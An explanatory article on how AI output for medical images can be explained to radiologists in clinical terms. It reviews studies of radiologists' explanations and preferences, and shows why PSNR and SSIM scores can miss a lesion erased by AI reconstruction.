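# Explaining AI Output to Radiologists in Clinical Terms

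## How radiologists read a scan and explain it to each other

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, ultrasounds and mammograms. Another doctor sends the patient with a question, and the radiologist answers it in a written report. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that analyse the same images tend to give their results in another form, such as a probability, a coloured patch or a box around a spot. Explaining AI output in clinical terms means turning these results into something a radiologist can check against the image and use in the report. How hard that is depends on how radiologists read a scan and what they tell each other about it.

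### One chest X-ray, from question to recommendation

A hypothetical 64-year-old patient has a cough, a fever and shortness of breath. The family doctor orders a chest X-ray and writes "pneumonia?" on the request. The radiologist will look over the whole film but has to answer that question in the report.

Healthy lung looks dark on an X-ray because air lets the beam through. This patient has a pale patch low in the right lung, and the radiologist's first job is to name it. The most general word is "opacity", which commits the radiologist to very little. A more specific term is "consolidation", which *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) defines as lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air in the tiny air sacs. If air-filled airways still show as dark branches inside the patch, the radiologist adds "air bronchogram". These terms all describe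 findings, which are things a radiologist sees and names on an image, not diseases.

In the impression, the radiologist states what the findings probably mean for the patient. Here, fever and cough make pneumonia the most likely explanation. But tumour can also replace the air in part of a lung, and a partly collapsed lobe looks pale too, though it is smaller than normal and often pulls neighbouring structures out of place. A ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings is called a differential diagnosis. The report usually ends with a recommendation, such as a second X-ray after treatment to check that the patch has gone.

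Before reaching a conclusion, the radiologist opens the prior, an earlier scan of the same patient. A patch that looked the same two years ago is probably a scar unrelated to this week's fever, while one that was absent last month fits an infection much better. Radiologists call a difference between the scans interval change, and describe a finding as new, worse, stable, improved or resolved.

A prior scan can change the follow-up plan even when the current image would look the same without it. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes a standard scoring system for lung cancer screening called Lung-RADS. ACR's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022) puts a solid 7 mm nodule in category 3 on a first screening scan, and the patient returns for a low-dose CT in six months. If an earlier scan shows that the nodule is new, it falls in category 4A and the patient returns in three months. If the nodule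 was already in category 3 six months ago and has not grown, it drops to category 2 and the patient goes back to yearly screening. A temporary category 0 applies when an earlier CT exists but has not yet arrived.

### What a colleague's explanation contains

Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, studied how radiologists justify a reading to someone else. They observed 13 radiologists from large US hospital systems, seven of them attendings (fully qualified) and six residents (still training in the specialty). In 90-minute video sessions, each interpreted about 12 chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients and explained them aloud, as if someone had asked for a second opinion. Before each image, the researchers told them to imagine that the listener was an attending radiologist, a resident or a medical student. Nobody replied to the explanations,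 because Kaufman and Kirsh wanted to match current AI explanations, which allow no dialogue.

They then transcribed the explanations, sorted the words and phrases by function, and found seven elements. Their simplified example, about a possible "ground glass opacity" (a hazy pale area), contains all seven.

1. **Region.** The speaker directs the listener to a place on the image, here just a "blob".
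2. **Named finding.** The speaker says the blob may be a ground-glass opacity and, for a listener who might not see why, points to its hazy shape.
3. **Impression.** The finding suggests an infection such as COVID-19, and since there is a pandemic on, that becomes the favoured reading.
4. **Clinical context and next step.** The speaker fits the conclusion to the patient's care, in this case by ordering a follow-up CT.
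5. **Hedges.** "Might" marks the finding as uncertain. Hedges can attach to any of the other elements.
6. **Alternatives.** The blob could be an artifact, a flaw in the picture with no counterpart in the lung.
7. **Help with the process.** If it is an artifact, the speaker would go on to check the tops of the lungs for other signs.

Radiologists usually explained a scan by describing what is visible and then what it means, though they do not always arrive at a reading in that order. One participant described starting from the clinical context, forming a hypothesis and then searching the film for evidence for or against it. Another looked first for areas that seemed "off" and built a hypothesis from those.

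Explanations were longer for less experienced listeners, averaging 110 words for attending radiologists, 151 for residents and 280 for students. Most of the extra material was teaching. Remarks on how to recognise a finding rose from an average of 0.23 per explanation for attendings to 1.85 for students, and remarks on the process of interpretation rose from 0.31 to 2.67. The number of distinct impression terms, which describe what the image might mean, rose much less, from 3.21 to 4.31.

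The subject of a radiologist's doubt matters as much as its strength. A radiologist who doubts that a shadow is real may want another image. If the shadow is certainly real but its meaning is unclear, another image may not help, and a blood test or the patient's history could be more useful. Kaufman and Kirsh distinguish doubt about the finding from doubt about its clinical meaning, and observe that most AI explanations give a single overall figure for both.

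The study was small and covered one disease, and the radiologists had to imagine their listeners. Their explanations for attendings and for residents mostly did not differ significantly, which the researchers attributed partly to how familiar COVID-19 had become. None of the reported tasks involved reading AI output. The study is good evidence of what radiologists include when they explain an X-ray, but it leaves open whether an AI explanation with the same elements would help them.

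### Shared words and shared scales

Radiologists can explain a scan to each other briefly because they already know the same terms. For the chest, the standard reference is the glossary of the Fleischner Society, an international group of specialists in chest imaging, now in its fourth version. Much of the glossary sets boundaries between terms. For example, a nodule measures up to 30 mm across, anything larger is a mass, and a nodule below 6 mm is a micronodule. The glossary also labels certain terms as descriptors, to distinguish them from terms that imply a diagnosis. "Opacity" and "consolidation" are both descriptors, so a radiologist can use either without claiming to know the cause.

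Radiologists' terms change over time. Bankier now reserves "ground-glass" for CT, where thin slices show whether vessels and airways remain visible through the haze. Kaufman and Kirsh coded the blob on their X-ray with the 2008 glossary, but under Bankier's rule it is simply an opacity. An AI system trained on older reports has presumably learned the older usage. Radiologists can also apply the same definition differently. Bankier acknowledges that they agree poorly, both with each other and with their own earlier readings, on whether a nodule is solid, part-solid or ground-glass.

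The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) introduced RadLex, a lexicon covering all of radiology, in 2005. It now has more than 75,000 terms, each with a code that reporting systems, research databases and AI programs can all use to identify the same concept.

Standard scoring systems, such as the ACR's BI-RADS for breast imaging, also attach an action to the description. In the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), the radiologist picks terms for a mass's shape, margin and density, then assigns an overall category. Category 4, "suspicious", calls for a tissue diagnosis, in practice a biopsy. It covers a likelihood of cancer from 2% to just under 95%, a range so wide that the ACR divides it into 4A, 4B and 4C. Category 3 carries a likelihood of at most 2% and leads to a follow-up, typically at six months.

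PI-RADS, for MRI of the prostate, ties the score to the action more loosely. It grades each suspicious area from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain clinically significant cancer. According to Ponsiglione, Brembilla and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, doctors generally consider a biopsy at 4 or 5 and avoid one at 1 or 2, but PI-RADS version 2.1 contains no biopsy rule because the decision also depends on the patient's other risks and on local expertise. A narrative review, *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy*, cites a cohort of 1,215 men in which the detection rate for significant cancer rose with the score, from 4.4% at 2 to 15% at 3, 39% at 4 and 74% at 5. The same review reports a twofold difference between centres in how readily they assign a 4 or 5, although Ponsiglione and colleagues call the score's reproducibility substantial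 to excellent. A radiologist who hears "PI-RADS 4" therefore knows roughly what the speaker saw and what usually follows, but may still want to know who did the scoring, since centres can differ.

### What an imaging AI produces

Imaging AI produces four main kinds of output. Some systems process the image itself, removing noise or reconstructing a usable picture from a faster scan. Ponsiglione, Schoots and Padhani (2026) credit deep-learning reconstruction with better prostate images and shorter examinations in *The evolving PI-RADS paradigm*. Other systems compute a score, such as the probability that a disease is present, which may also determine the scan's place in the radiologist's queue. A third type marks a region with a box, an outline or a heat map (a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the model's output). The newest type writes text, from a single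 sentence to a full draft report. Products often combine several of these.

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, the Stanford radiologist who led the development of RadLex, says detection and triage software can slow radiologists' work down because someone has to investigate every detection and sort the true from the false. An explanation ought to help with that sorting.

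Kaufman and Kirsh take their example of what radiologists get instead from CheXpert, a well-known chest X-ray project. The example shows the X-ray with a heat map over it and the line "Pulmonary edema, p = 0.824". Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lungs, often from a failing heart. The table compares that output with an invented colleague's explanation of a similar film, using Kaufman and Kirsh's seven elements plus the prior.

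| Element | A colleague might say | The AI output gives |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Start at the outer edges of both lower lungs, then look at the corners above the diaphragm | Coloured areas, in no order |
| Named finding | Fine lines at right angles to the lung's edge (thickened septa), and a little fluid around the lungs | Nothing |
| Impression | Edema, probably from heart failure | "Pulmonary edema", with no cause |
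| Context and next step | The patient has known heart disease; treat, then repeat the film | Nothing |
| Hedge | Sure of the lines, less sure of the cause | One number for everything |
| Alternative | Tumour can thicken the septa too, and a CT would help tell them apart | Nothing |
| Help with the process | For a student, how to find the lines | Nothing |
| Prior | The lines were not there in March | Nothing |

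The lack of a named finding is probably the most serious gap. A radiologist who hears "thickened septa" can look for the lines and say whether they are there, while a red area over the lower lungs shows only that something in it affected the system's output. In a follow-up paper, *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) argue that an explanation built in clinical steps would let the user cross-examine the system and decide when to rely on it.

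An experienced radiologist might say that the red area is enough, since an expert can find the lines unaided. The 2022 counts partly support this, because speakers seldom explained to an attending how to recognise a finding. But they still named the finding and discussed what it could mean. In 2023, Kaufman and Kirsh suggested showing a short explanation first and more on request, which would suit the expert and still help the student.

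### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose an AI system supplied every entry in the middle column, and a radiologist found the lines on the film exactly where the text puts them. This would confirm that the film supports the diagnosis, but not that the lines influenced the figure of 0.824.

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to an expert. For example, portable X-ray machines are used mostly on very sick patients, so a model might learn to score edema higher whenever it detects the small marker that technicians place on portable films. A heat map that highlights the marker would be faithful, even though it would look absurd to a radiologist. If the explanation were instead a fluent sentence about thickened septa, it would be unfaithful but convincing, and the radiologist would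 not learn what they most need to know, which is that the score will be too high for healthy patients with portable films.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking radiologists to rate an explanation, or by comparing a highlighted region with one an expert has drawn. To test faithfulness, they have to erase the marker or the lines from the image and see whether the model's score changes.

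Human explanations are not perfect records of thought either. Kaufman and Kirsh's participants mostly explained in order from region to impression, apparently even when they had started from a hunch and worked backwards. Colleagues tolerate this because they know roughly how another radiologist sees and can guess where one is likely to go wrong. They lack that background knowledge about a model. Kaufman and Kirsh point out that a classifier may respond to slight changes in shading or texture that radiologists have no word for. If so, a faithful account of its output might contain no recognisable finding, and a translation into "septa" and "effusion" would be clearer because it left out what the model used.

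## What radiologists say they want from an explanation

Researchers have invented many ways to explain a model's output but have seldom asked radiologists which ones they want. For *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents from several hospitals in one metropolitan area. Of the 30 questions, 28 were multiple choice. About half of the respondents had no significant experience with machine learning, the technique behind current imaging AI.

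### What 46 respondents chose

The central question was what would make a model explainable, and respondents could pick several answers. The table compares residents with senior radiologists (those with more than ten years' experience), who made up 30% of the sample, or about 14 people.

| What would make a model explainable | Residents (20) | Senior radiologists (about 14) |
|---|---|---|
| It bases its prediction on relevant imaging features | 70% | 86% |
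| It provides a heat map of where it attends | 65% | 79% |
| It gives standard terms and scores, such as BI-RADS | 0% | 86% |

Both groups also chose written explanations and representative cases, which are typical examples of a diagnosis. Counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to differ for the model to give another answer, came last at 33%.

The order of the top answers means little in groups this small. The counts for imaging features and heat maps differ by only one person among the seniors and one among the residents. But most people in both groups wanted to know which imaging features the model uses and which parts of the image influence its output.

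The split over standard scores is much larger, at about 12 of 14 seniors against none of the 20 residents. Seniors may value a score because it links the findings to a recommended action. But residents learn the same scoring systems, and the result surprised Ketabi and colleagues. The wording or layout of the question may have affected the answers, so another survey should repeat the finding before developers conclude that residents have no use for a BI-RADS category.

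The answer about relevant features is also hard to interpret. For a lung nodule, a radiologist might think of a spiky margin, but the researchers' example was "radiomics", measurements that software computes from the image, such as how uneven its texture is. A radiologist who chose this answer could therefore get a texture statistic when they wanted a description of the margin. The respondents seem to have had visible findings in mind, since 44 of the 46 said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues.

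This answer also concerns what the model should rely on, rather than what it displays, such as a heat map or a score. A list of sensible findings printed beside the prediction would therefore meet the request only if the model had actually relied on those findings.

### Reasons to use a model without an explanation

Of the 46 respondents, 42 said they could not trust a model without explainability. Yet most said such a model could still enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. These answers are compatible if radiologists are willing to use a tool they do not fully trust and check its output against the scan. When judging a model's output, respondents put task performance first, the model's confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. Most also wanted validation at outside sites (78%) and prospective validation, which tests a model on new patients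 as they arrive (74%).

Many respondents also wanted to know how developers had prepared the data and trained the model, and to have a way to give feedback on its predictions. A heat map concerns a single image, so it cannot describe the training data. A hospital could get information about the data and training from the developer once, before buying the system, but each scan needs its own explanation of the model's prediction.

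Bias in the data or training was a major concern for 86% of the seniors and 45% of the residents. Only half of the seniors thought that an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias, and the rest were unsure. Their caution seems reasonable, because a heat map might show that a model is responding to a marker on the film, but it would not show, for example, that the training set contained few young women.

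If a model contradicted their diagnosis, only three respondents would dismiss it outright. Sixteen residents and ten seniors would examine its explanation, and many seniors would also ask a colleague or consult the literature. But disagreements may take up little of the working day. Respondents most wanted AI to manage the workflow, handle routine diagnostic tasks and flag urgent findings, and very few chose help with rare or difficult cases. An explanation for a flagged scan would have to be quick to read.

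### What other doctors ask for

In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who order scans and act on the reports. Both groups said the most common way to explain a chest X-ray result was to compare it with the patient's earlier images or another type of scan, such as a CT. Ketabi and colleagues report no comparison option in their central question, so their ranking cannot show how much radiologists want comparisons with earlier images.

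For results from an AI system, the referring physicians also wanted marks on the X-ray and comparisons with the same region in other patients. They said they would be most likely to need an explanation when they disagreed with the system or were unsure who was right. Only a third expressed trust in an "AI radiologist", while 38 of the 39 were likely to trust a human one.

Xie and colleagues then designed a prototype with three physicians and tested it on four other doctors and two medical students. The testers rated comparisons with other images the most helpful features. From this work, the researchers distinguished explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from justification, which offers outside evidence that the result is right. For example, an earlier image can justify a diagnosis even if the model never received that image.

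Users can easily mistake a justification, which helps them check a diagnosis, for an explanation of how the model reached it. The prototype's model analysed one X-ray at a time, but because the screen also showed priors for comparison, two testers thought the model had analysed those too.

Xie and colleagues recommend more explanation for radiologists and more justification for referring physicians. The evidence for their advice about radiologists is thin. In their survey, they asked only the referring physicians about AI. One radiologist helped with the design, and none of the six testers was a radiologist.

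Time pressure also affects what doctors want. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care group to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected, and the emergency group to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had driven the prediction and what information the model lacked. They thought seeing similar patients could help with a diagnosis but had little appeal when time was short. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would overload clinicians who had to act at once.

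These clinicians were responding to vital signs and triage notes, and a radiologist reading a routine scan usually has more time. The interviews are also not fully independent of the 2026 survey, because Ketabi and colleagues, several of whom work at the same hospital, drew on them to design their questionnaire. *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) argues more generally that the right explanation depends on the user and the situation. In its imagined stroke case, a short phrase may be enough while the patient waits for treatment, and a fuller account can come later.

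### Why counterfactuals rank low

The low score for counterfactuals is puzzling, because doctors already use contrasts to explain scans. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 18 of the 77 participants named further differential diagnoses as a way to explain a chest X-ray result. One doctor might tell another, "If this were a collapsed lobe, I would expect the structures next to it to be pulled out of place." This compares two diagnoses and tells the listener what to look for.

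A model's counterfactual usually shows the smallest change to an image that would change the output. The result may be a second X-ray in which a patch is slightly darker. The radiologist has to find the difference, decide whether it means anything and remember that the second image belongs to no real patient. Radiologists would not explain a mammogram to a colleague this way. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, a paper on symptom-checker apps, gives the example of a system that would not have diagnosed a tumour from a mammogram if certain pixels had not been white.

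"Counterfactual explanations" may also have received fewer votes because of the term itself. Respondents with little experience of machine learning had to judge it from a questionnaire, and "heat map" is easier to picture. The testers in Xie and colleagues' study, by contrast, saw real normal and abnormal examples of the same region and rated them among the most helpful features.

Clinicians who have seen actual counterfactuals are less negative about them. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed three explanations of a predicted heart-failure risk to 15 heart specialists, nurses and other clinicians in Germany. Twelve preferred a bar chart of how much each laboratory value contributed. Counterfactuals came second on average, ahead of a written rule, and several participants liked them because they suggested what to treat. Some participants misread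 separate scenarios as successive steps, and Haas and colleagues warn that the scenarios were not validated treatment advice. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, tested the same three types of explanation on 39 hospital nurses and physicians. Showing each input's contribution worked best, but participants also understood the counterfactuals, and nearly half preferred to see several types together.

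Both studies used patient measurements, not images, which probably matters because a doctor can treat a high potassium level, but a radiologist cannot act on being told that a paler patch would have raised the score. In *GANterfactual*, participants without medical training found counterfactual images more satisfying than heat maps, perhaps because heat maps left them to work out why a region mattered, which radiologists can often do unaided.

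The survey therefore gives developers little reason to abandon contrasts. A third of the respondents chose counterfactuals even though they saw only a label for that option. The survey did not offer the kind of contrast a colleague would make, which names two diagnoses and the findings that separate them. Research on counterfactual images continues, but *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves whether clinicians find them useful to future work.

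### Ten radiologists try three explanations

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) asked ten specialist radiologists from eight UK institutions to stage lung cancers, which means grading the main tumour, the lymph nodes and any distant spread. They used PET-CT, which combines a CT scan with a map of how much radioactive sugar the tissues absorb. Each radiologist staged three cases. For each case, they saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system and then an explanation, and could revise their staging after each.

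The explanations were a heat map, a plot of how the system grouped cases by learned features, and a decision tree that laid out its staging rules. Radiologists rated how likely they were to adopt the system with each explanation, compared with an unexplained system, on a five-point scale where 3 meant no more likely. The median scores were 5 for the heat map, 4.5 for the feature plot and 4 for the decision tree. Six radiologists ranked the heat map first because it was simple and fitted their routine. But its median usefulness score was the lowest, at 3.5 compared with 4 for each of the others, because it showed which spots the system had detected but not how it had reached the stage.

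Across all the cases, radiologists revised only one stage after seeing an explanation. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the participants had too little time to build trust, or that the recommended stage alone often showed which spots the system had counted.

The feature plot was the least popular, partly because it was hard to read. But it exposed a flaw in the simulated system, which relied on an oversimplified measure of distance from the main tumour. Participants often blamed such faults on the explanation instead of the model. A developer who went by the ratings alone might remove the plot that revealed the flaw.

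The ratings warrant caution. A consultant radiologist prepared the explanations from real reports, so the heat maps had none of the errors that software might introduce. Everyone saw the heat map first and the decision tree last. The statistical test for usefulness checked only whether scores were above 1, the lowest possible answer. All ten participants are listed as authors, along with staff of Mirada Medical, whose software displayed the scans.

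### Preference and benefit

A preference study measures whether people like an explanation, find it clear or expect to use it. To measure whether it helps them, researchers have to compare their diagnoses with the correct ones and count how often the explanation helps them accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) collected both ratings and diagnoses from 33 physicians and medical students, about four of them in radiology. It tested eight forms of explanation for chest X-rays, each with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis.

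The participants rated a box around the abnormality combined with a written report best on every measure, with 4.18 out of 5 for understandability and 3.88 for practical use. They still gave a false diagnosis in 32% of cases with this explanation, and a partly false one in another 20%. This shows that doctors can rate an explanation highest and still make many mistakes with it, but the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital because half of the AI diagnoses were wrong by design.

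Heat maps scored 2.73 for understandability here, below the 3.24 for no explanation, although they were popular with Ketabi's respondents and Baskerville's radiologists. The results may differ because the survey asked about heat maps in general and the staging study used flawless ones. The participants also differed, as most of Wagner and Schlippe's were not radiologists.

Radiologists may prefer reports partly because the format is familiar. Wagner and Schlippe suggest this is one reason reports seemed more complete than pictures alone. The four radiologists in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* likewise favoured text because it matched the way they report findings region by region. A familiar format saves effort and makes each statement easier to check, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing because it reads like a colleague's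 report.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation may create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. Satisfaction ratings are poorly suited to detecting this problem, because users persuaded by a bad explanation will probably rate it highly. Ketabi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also measure how an explanation affects radiologists' performance on the task.

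## Image-quality scores and diagnostic quality

Some AI systems process a scan before anyone interprets it. They make no diagnosis to explain, but a radiologist looking for a small lesion still needs to know whether it would be visible in the processed image. Developers usually score these images with PSNR and SSIM, which measure how closely a processed image matches a reference image. A close match does not always mean the image is good enough for a diagnosis.

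### How AI reconstructs and cleans up a scan

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that add up to an image. A computer turns these measurements, known as k-space, into a picture with a calculation called a Fourier transform. Recording all of k-space takes minutes, and the patient has to lie still throughout. A faster scan skips some lines of k-space. An acceleration factor of 4 means that the scanner records 25% of the lines (Noordman, Yakar and colleagues, 2023, *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*). A plain Fourier transform of the recorded data gives an image with overlapping ghost copies of the anatomy.

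To train a network to repair such images, developers take complete scans and delete part of the k-space data. The network produces an image from the remaining data, and the training software compares it with the original and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After thousands of examples, the network fills the gaps with whatever best fits both the measurements and the usual appearance of a brain or a knee. Denoising works in much the same way, with a network smoothing the grainier images that CT produces at lower radiation doses.

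Patients benefit from shorter MRI scans and lower radiation doses. But in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) stress that AI cannot by itself add information about the individual patient. If a faint lesion left no trace in the measurements, the network can only fill its place with tissue that looks typical. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews AI imaging products before they go on sale.

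Developers report PSNR and SSIM partly because training already requires a measure of the difference between two images, commonly SSIM or the mean squared error from which PSNR is calculated. The scores can also be computed without radiologists, and research groups can use them to compare methods on the same public data. However, developers may end up testing a network with the same measure they trained it to improve.

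### What PSNR and SSIM calculate

The mean squared error (MSE) compares two images pixel by pixel:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the processed image, yᵢ is the brightness of the same pixel in the reference, and N is the number of pixels. The symbol Σ means the squared differences for all pixels are added. In a three-dimensional scan, the pixels are small blocks called voxels.

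The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this error relative to the brightness range of the image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest brightness value, and the result is in decibels (dB). If a typical pixel is wrong by 1% of MAX, then MAX² is 10,000 times the MSE and the PSNR is 40 dB. Halving the MSE raises the PSNR by about 3 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the images one small window at a time. For each pair of matching windows, x and y, it multiplies three terms:

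- Luminance: (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)
- Contrast: (2σₓσᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)
- Structure: (σₓᵧ + c₃) / (σₓσᵧ + c₃)

For each window, μ is the average brightness and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies. The covariance, σₓᵧ, is high when the light and dark pixels of one window line up with those of the other. The small constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the SSIM of the whole image is the average over all windows. An SSIM of 0.94 therefore does not mean that the image preserves 94% of lesions or that a diagnosis made from it has a 94% chance of being right.

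### Erasing a stroke from a brain scan

Suppose a patient has an acute stroke of 100 mm³, about the size of a pea, in a brain of 1.4 litres. Reconstruction A shows the stroke. Reconstruction B is identical except that it shows normal-looking tissue in place of the stroke. We can calculate the difference between their PSNRs from the definitions above.

Assume that A has the same average squared error, E, everywhere in the brain. The stroke takes up a fraction f of the brain's volume, where f = 100 / 1,400,000, or about 0.00007. In B, the squared error inside the stroke is r times as large as E, and the error elsewhere is unchanged. The overall error of B is then:

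MSE of B = f · rE + (1 − f) · E = E · [1 + f(r − 1)]

MAX cancels when one PSNR is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

PSNR of A − PSNR of B = 10 · log₁₀[1 + f(r − 1)]

If r is 100, the term in square brackets is about 1.007 and the difference is 0.03 dB. A PSNR of 40.00 dB would fall to 39.97 dB, even though the stroke has disappeared from the image.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in their review of 263 studies, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. They apply it to brains of 1.2 to 1.6 litres, again with r = 100.

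| Erased lesion | Volume | Fall in PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Microhaemorrhage (a tiny bleed) | 5 mm³ | 0.0013–0.0018 dB |
| Lacunar infarct (a small, deep stroke) | 100 mm³ | 0.027–0.036 dB |
| Cortical infarct (a stroke near the brain's surface) | 500 mm³ | 0.13–0.18 dB |

Developers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so losing the microhaemorrhage would not normally change the published figure. Losing the lacunar infarct would change it by less than the usual gap between competing methods. In the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a public MRI reconstruction competition, the four best entries at fourfold acceleration had PSNRs between 39.72 and 39.91 dB, according to *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020). That 0.19 dB spread is about six times the change in PSNR from losing the infarct.

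The result depends heavily on the assumed value of r. Because the errors are squared, an r of 100 means the brightness error inside the stroke is ten times the typical error. At 40 dB, the stroke would have stood out from the tissue that replaced it by 10% of MAX. Some acute strokes are much brighter than that on the MRI sequences designed to show them. If the stroke stood out by 50% of MAX, r would be 2,500 and PSNR would fall by about 0.7 dB. A developer might notice a drop of that size, but a slight increase in noise across the whole brain would cause the same drop.

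Squaring also removes the sign of the error. Erasing a bright spot lowers PSNR by the same amount as adding a false one of the same size and brightness, though the first could lead to a missed stroke and the second to a false alarm.

No equally simple formula gives the change in SSIM when a lesion is erased, but averaging dilutes that change too, because the erasure affects only the windows that overlap the lesion. Noordman and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which SSIM hardly differed between images with and without lesions.

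The calculations above involve no patients. They prove that a reconstruction can lose a lesion and still get an excellent score, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Whether the scores agree with radiologists

Comparing PSNR and SSIM with radiologists' assessments of the same images is the direct way to test whether the scores reflect diagnostic quality, but few brain MRI studies have collected both. Of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, 84 recorded a score of this kind and 57 included human readers, but only 18 did both on the same data. None reported how well the scores ranked AI-reconstructed brain images compared with radiologists' diagnostic assessments. The true numbers may be higher, because the reviewers based most of their categories on titles and abstracts.

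Many studies also could not have tested whether a network erases a stroke, as in the example above. Mai and colleagues found no study that used a benchmark dataset curated for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain, and many of the public datasets consist of scans of healthy volunteers.

Radiologists' opinions are also an inconsistent standard, because they often disagree about image quality. Six radiologists ranked the finalists in the 2020 fastMRI challenge by how well the images showed disease. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.46 at fourfold acceleration and 0.39 at eightfold. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) reports that agreement generally improved as the entries' SSIM scores moved further apart, so some of the disagreement probably came from ranking images that were almost equally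 good.

How much radiologists agree also depends on whether they score images or rank them. In *Interobserver variability in quality assessment of magnetic resonance images*, radiologists scored images from 1 to 5 and agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two readers who put images in the same order can still have a low kappa if one of them scores more harshly. Mai and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which radiologists agreed 70% of the time when they ranked images but only 25% of the time when they scored them.

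A larger and more recent comparison appears in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 323 chest X-rays from a Cambridge hospital trust and made 1,571 altered versions by changing settings such as contrast and sharpness. Five radiologists and reporting radiographers (imaging staff who also write reports) used a four-point scale to rate how usable each version was for diagnosis. The researchers adjusted for harsh and lenient raters, averaged the ratings, and calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

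| Metric | What it measures | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| HaarPSI | Similarity of local edges at coarse and fine scales | 0.87 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | SSIM at several resolutions | 0.84 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | 0.78 |
| Root mean squared error | Square root of the MSE | 0.66 |
| PSNR | MSE relative to the brightness range | 0.52 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal relative to noise, without a reference image | 0.21 |

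Fytas and colleagues conclude that common metrics such as SSIM and PSNR often fail to match expert judgement. Their figures support this much better for PSNR than for SSIM. The five experts' rankings correlated with each other at only 0.34 to 0.74, so SSIM's correlation of 0.78 with their average is respectable.

PSNR may have done badly because a uniform change in brightness produces an error in every pixel, even though a radiologist can still read the image. PSNR and root mean squared error are computed from the same squared differences and would rank images identically if MAX were the same for every image, so the gap between them must come from how the software scaled the images or chose MAX. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) likewise lists PSNR's sensitivity to brightness scaling as a known weakness, along with SSIM's tendency to underestimate blurring.

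Fytas and colleagues changed the look of whole X-rays but did not remove or add lesions. Their experiment shows which metric best matches expert opinion about contrast and sharpness. An AI reconstruction can fail in other ways, so HaarPSI's high score does not solve the problem of the missing stroke.

### When the scores work

Earlier MRI studies gave mixed results. In 2020, Mason and colleagues had five radiologists score 414 deliberately degraded images of the brain and abdomen. According to Noordman and colleagues, SSIM and root mean squared error matched the radiologists' scores less closely than some less common metrics did, including visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the reference image's visual information survives.

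PSNR and SSIM did much better in a study of head movement. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (Marchetto, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of 31 healthy volunteers who lay still for one scan and moved their heads on purpose during others. All five metrics that compare an image with a reference, including PSNR and SSIM, correlated strongly with the ratings of radiologists and radiographers.

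The correlations depended heavily on how Marchetto and colleagues prepared the images. More than 60% of each image was empty background, and the correlations fell sharply when the calculation included it. Some ways of scaling the brightness also weakened them. Two groups can therefore report different PSNRs for equally good images, so a PSNR is hard to interpret without details of how it was calculated.

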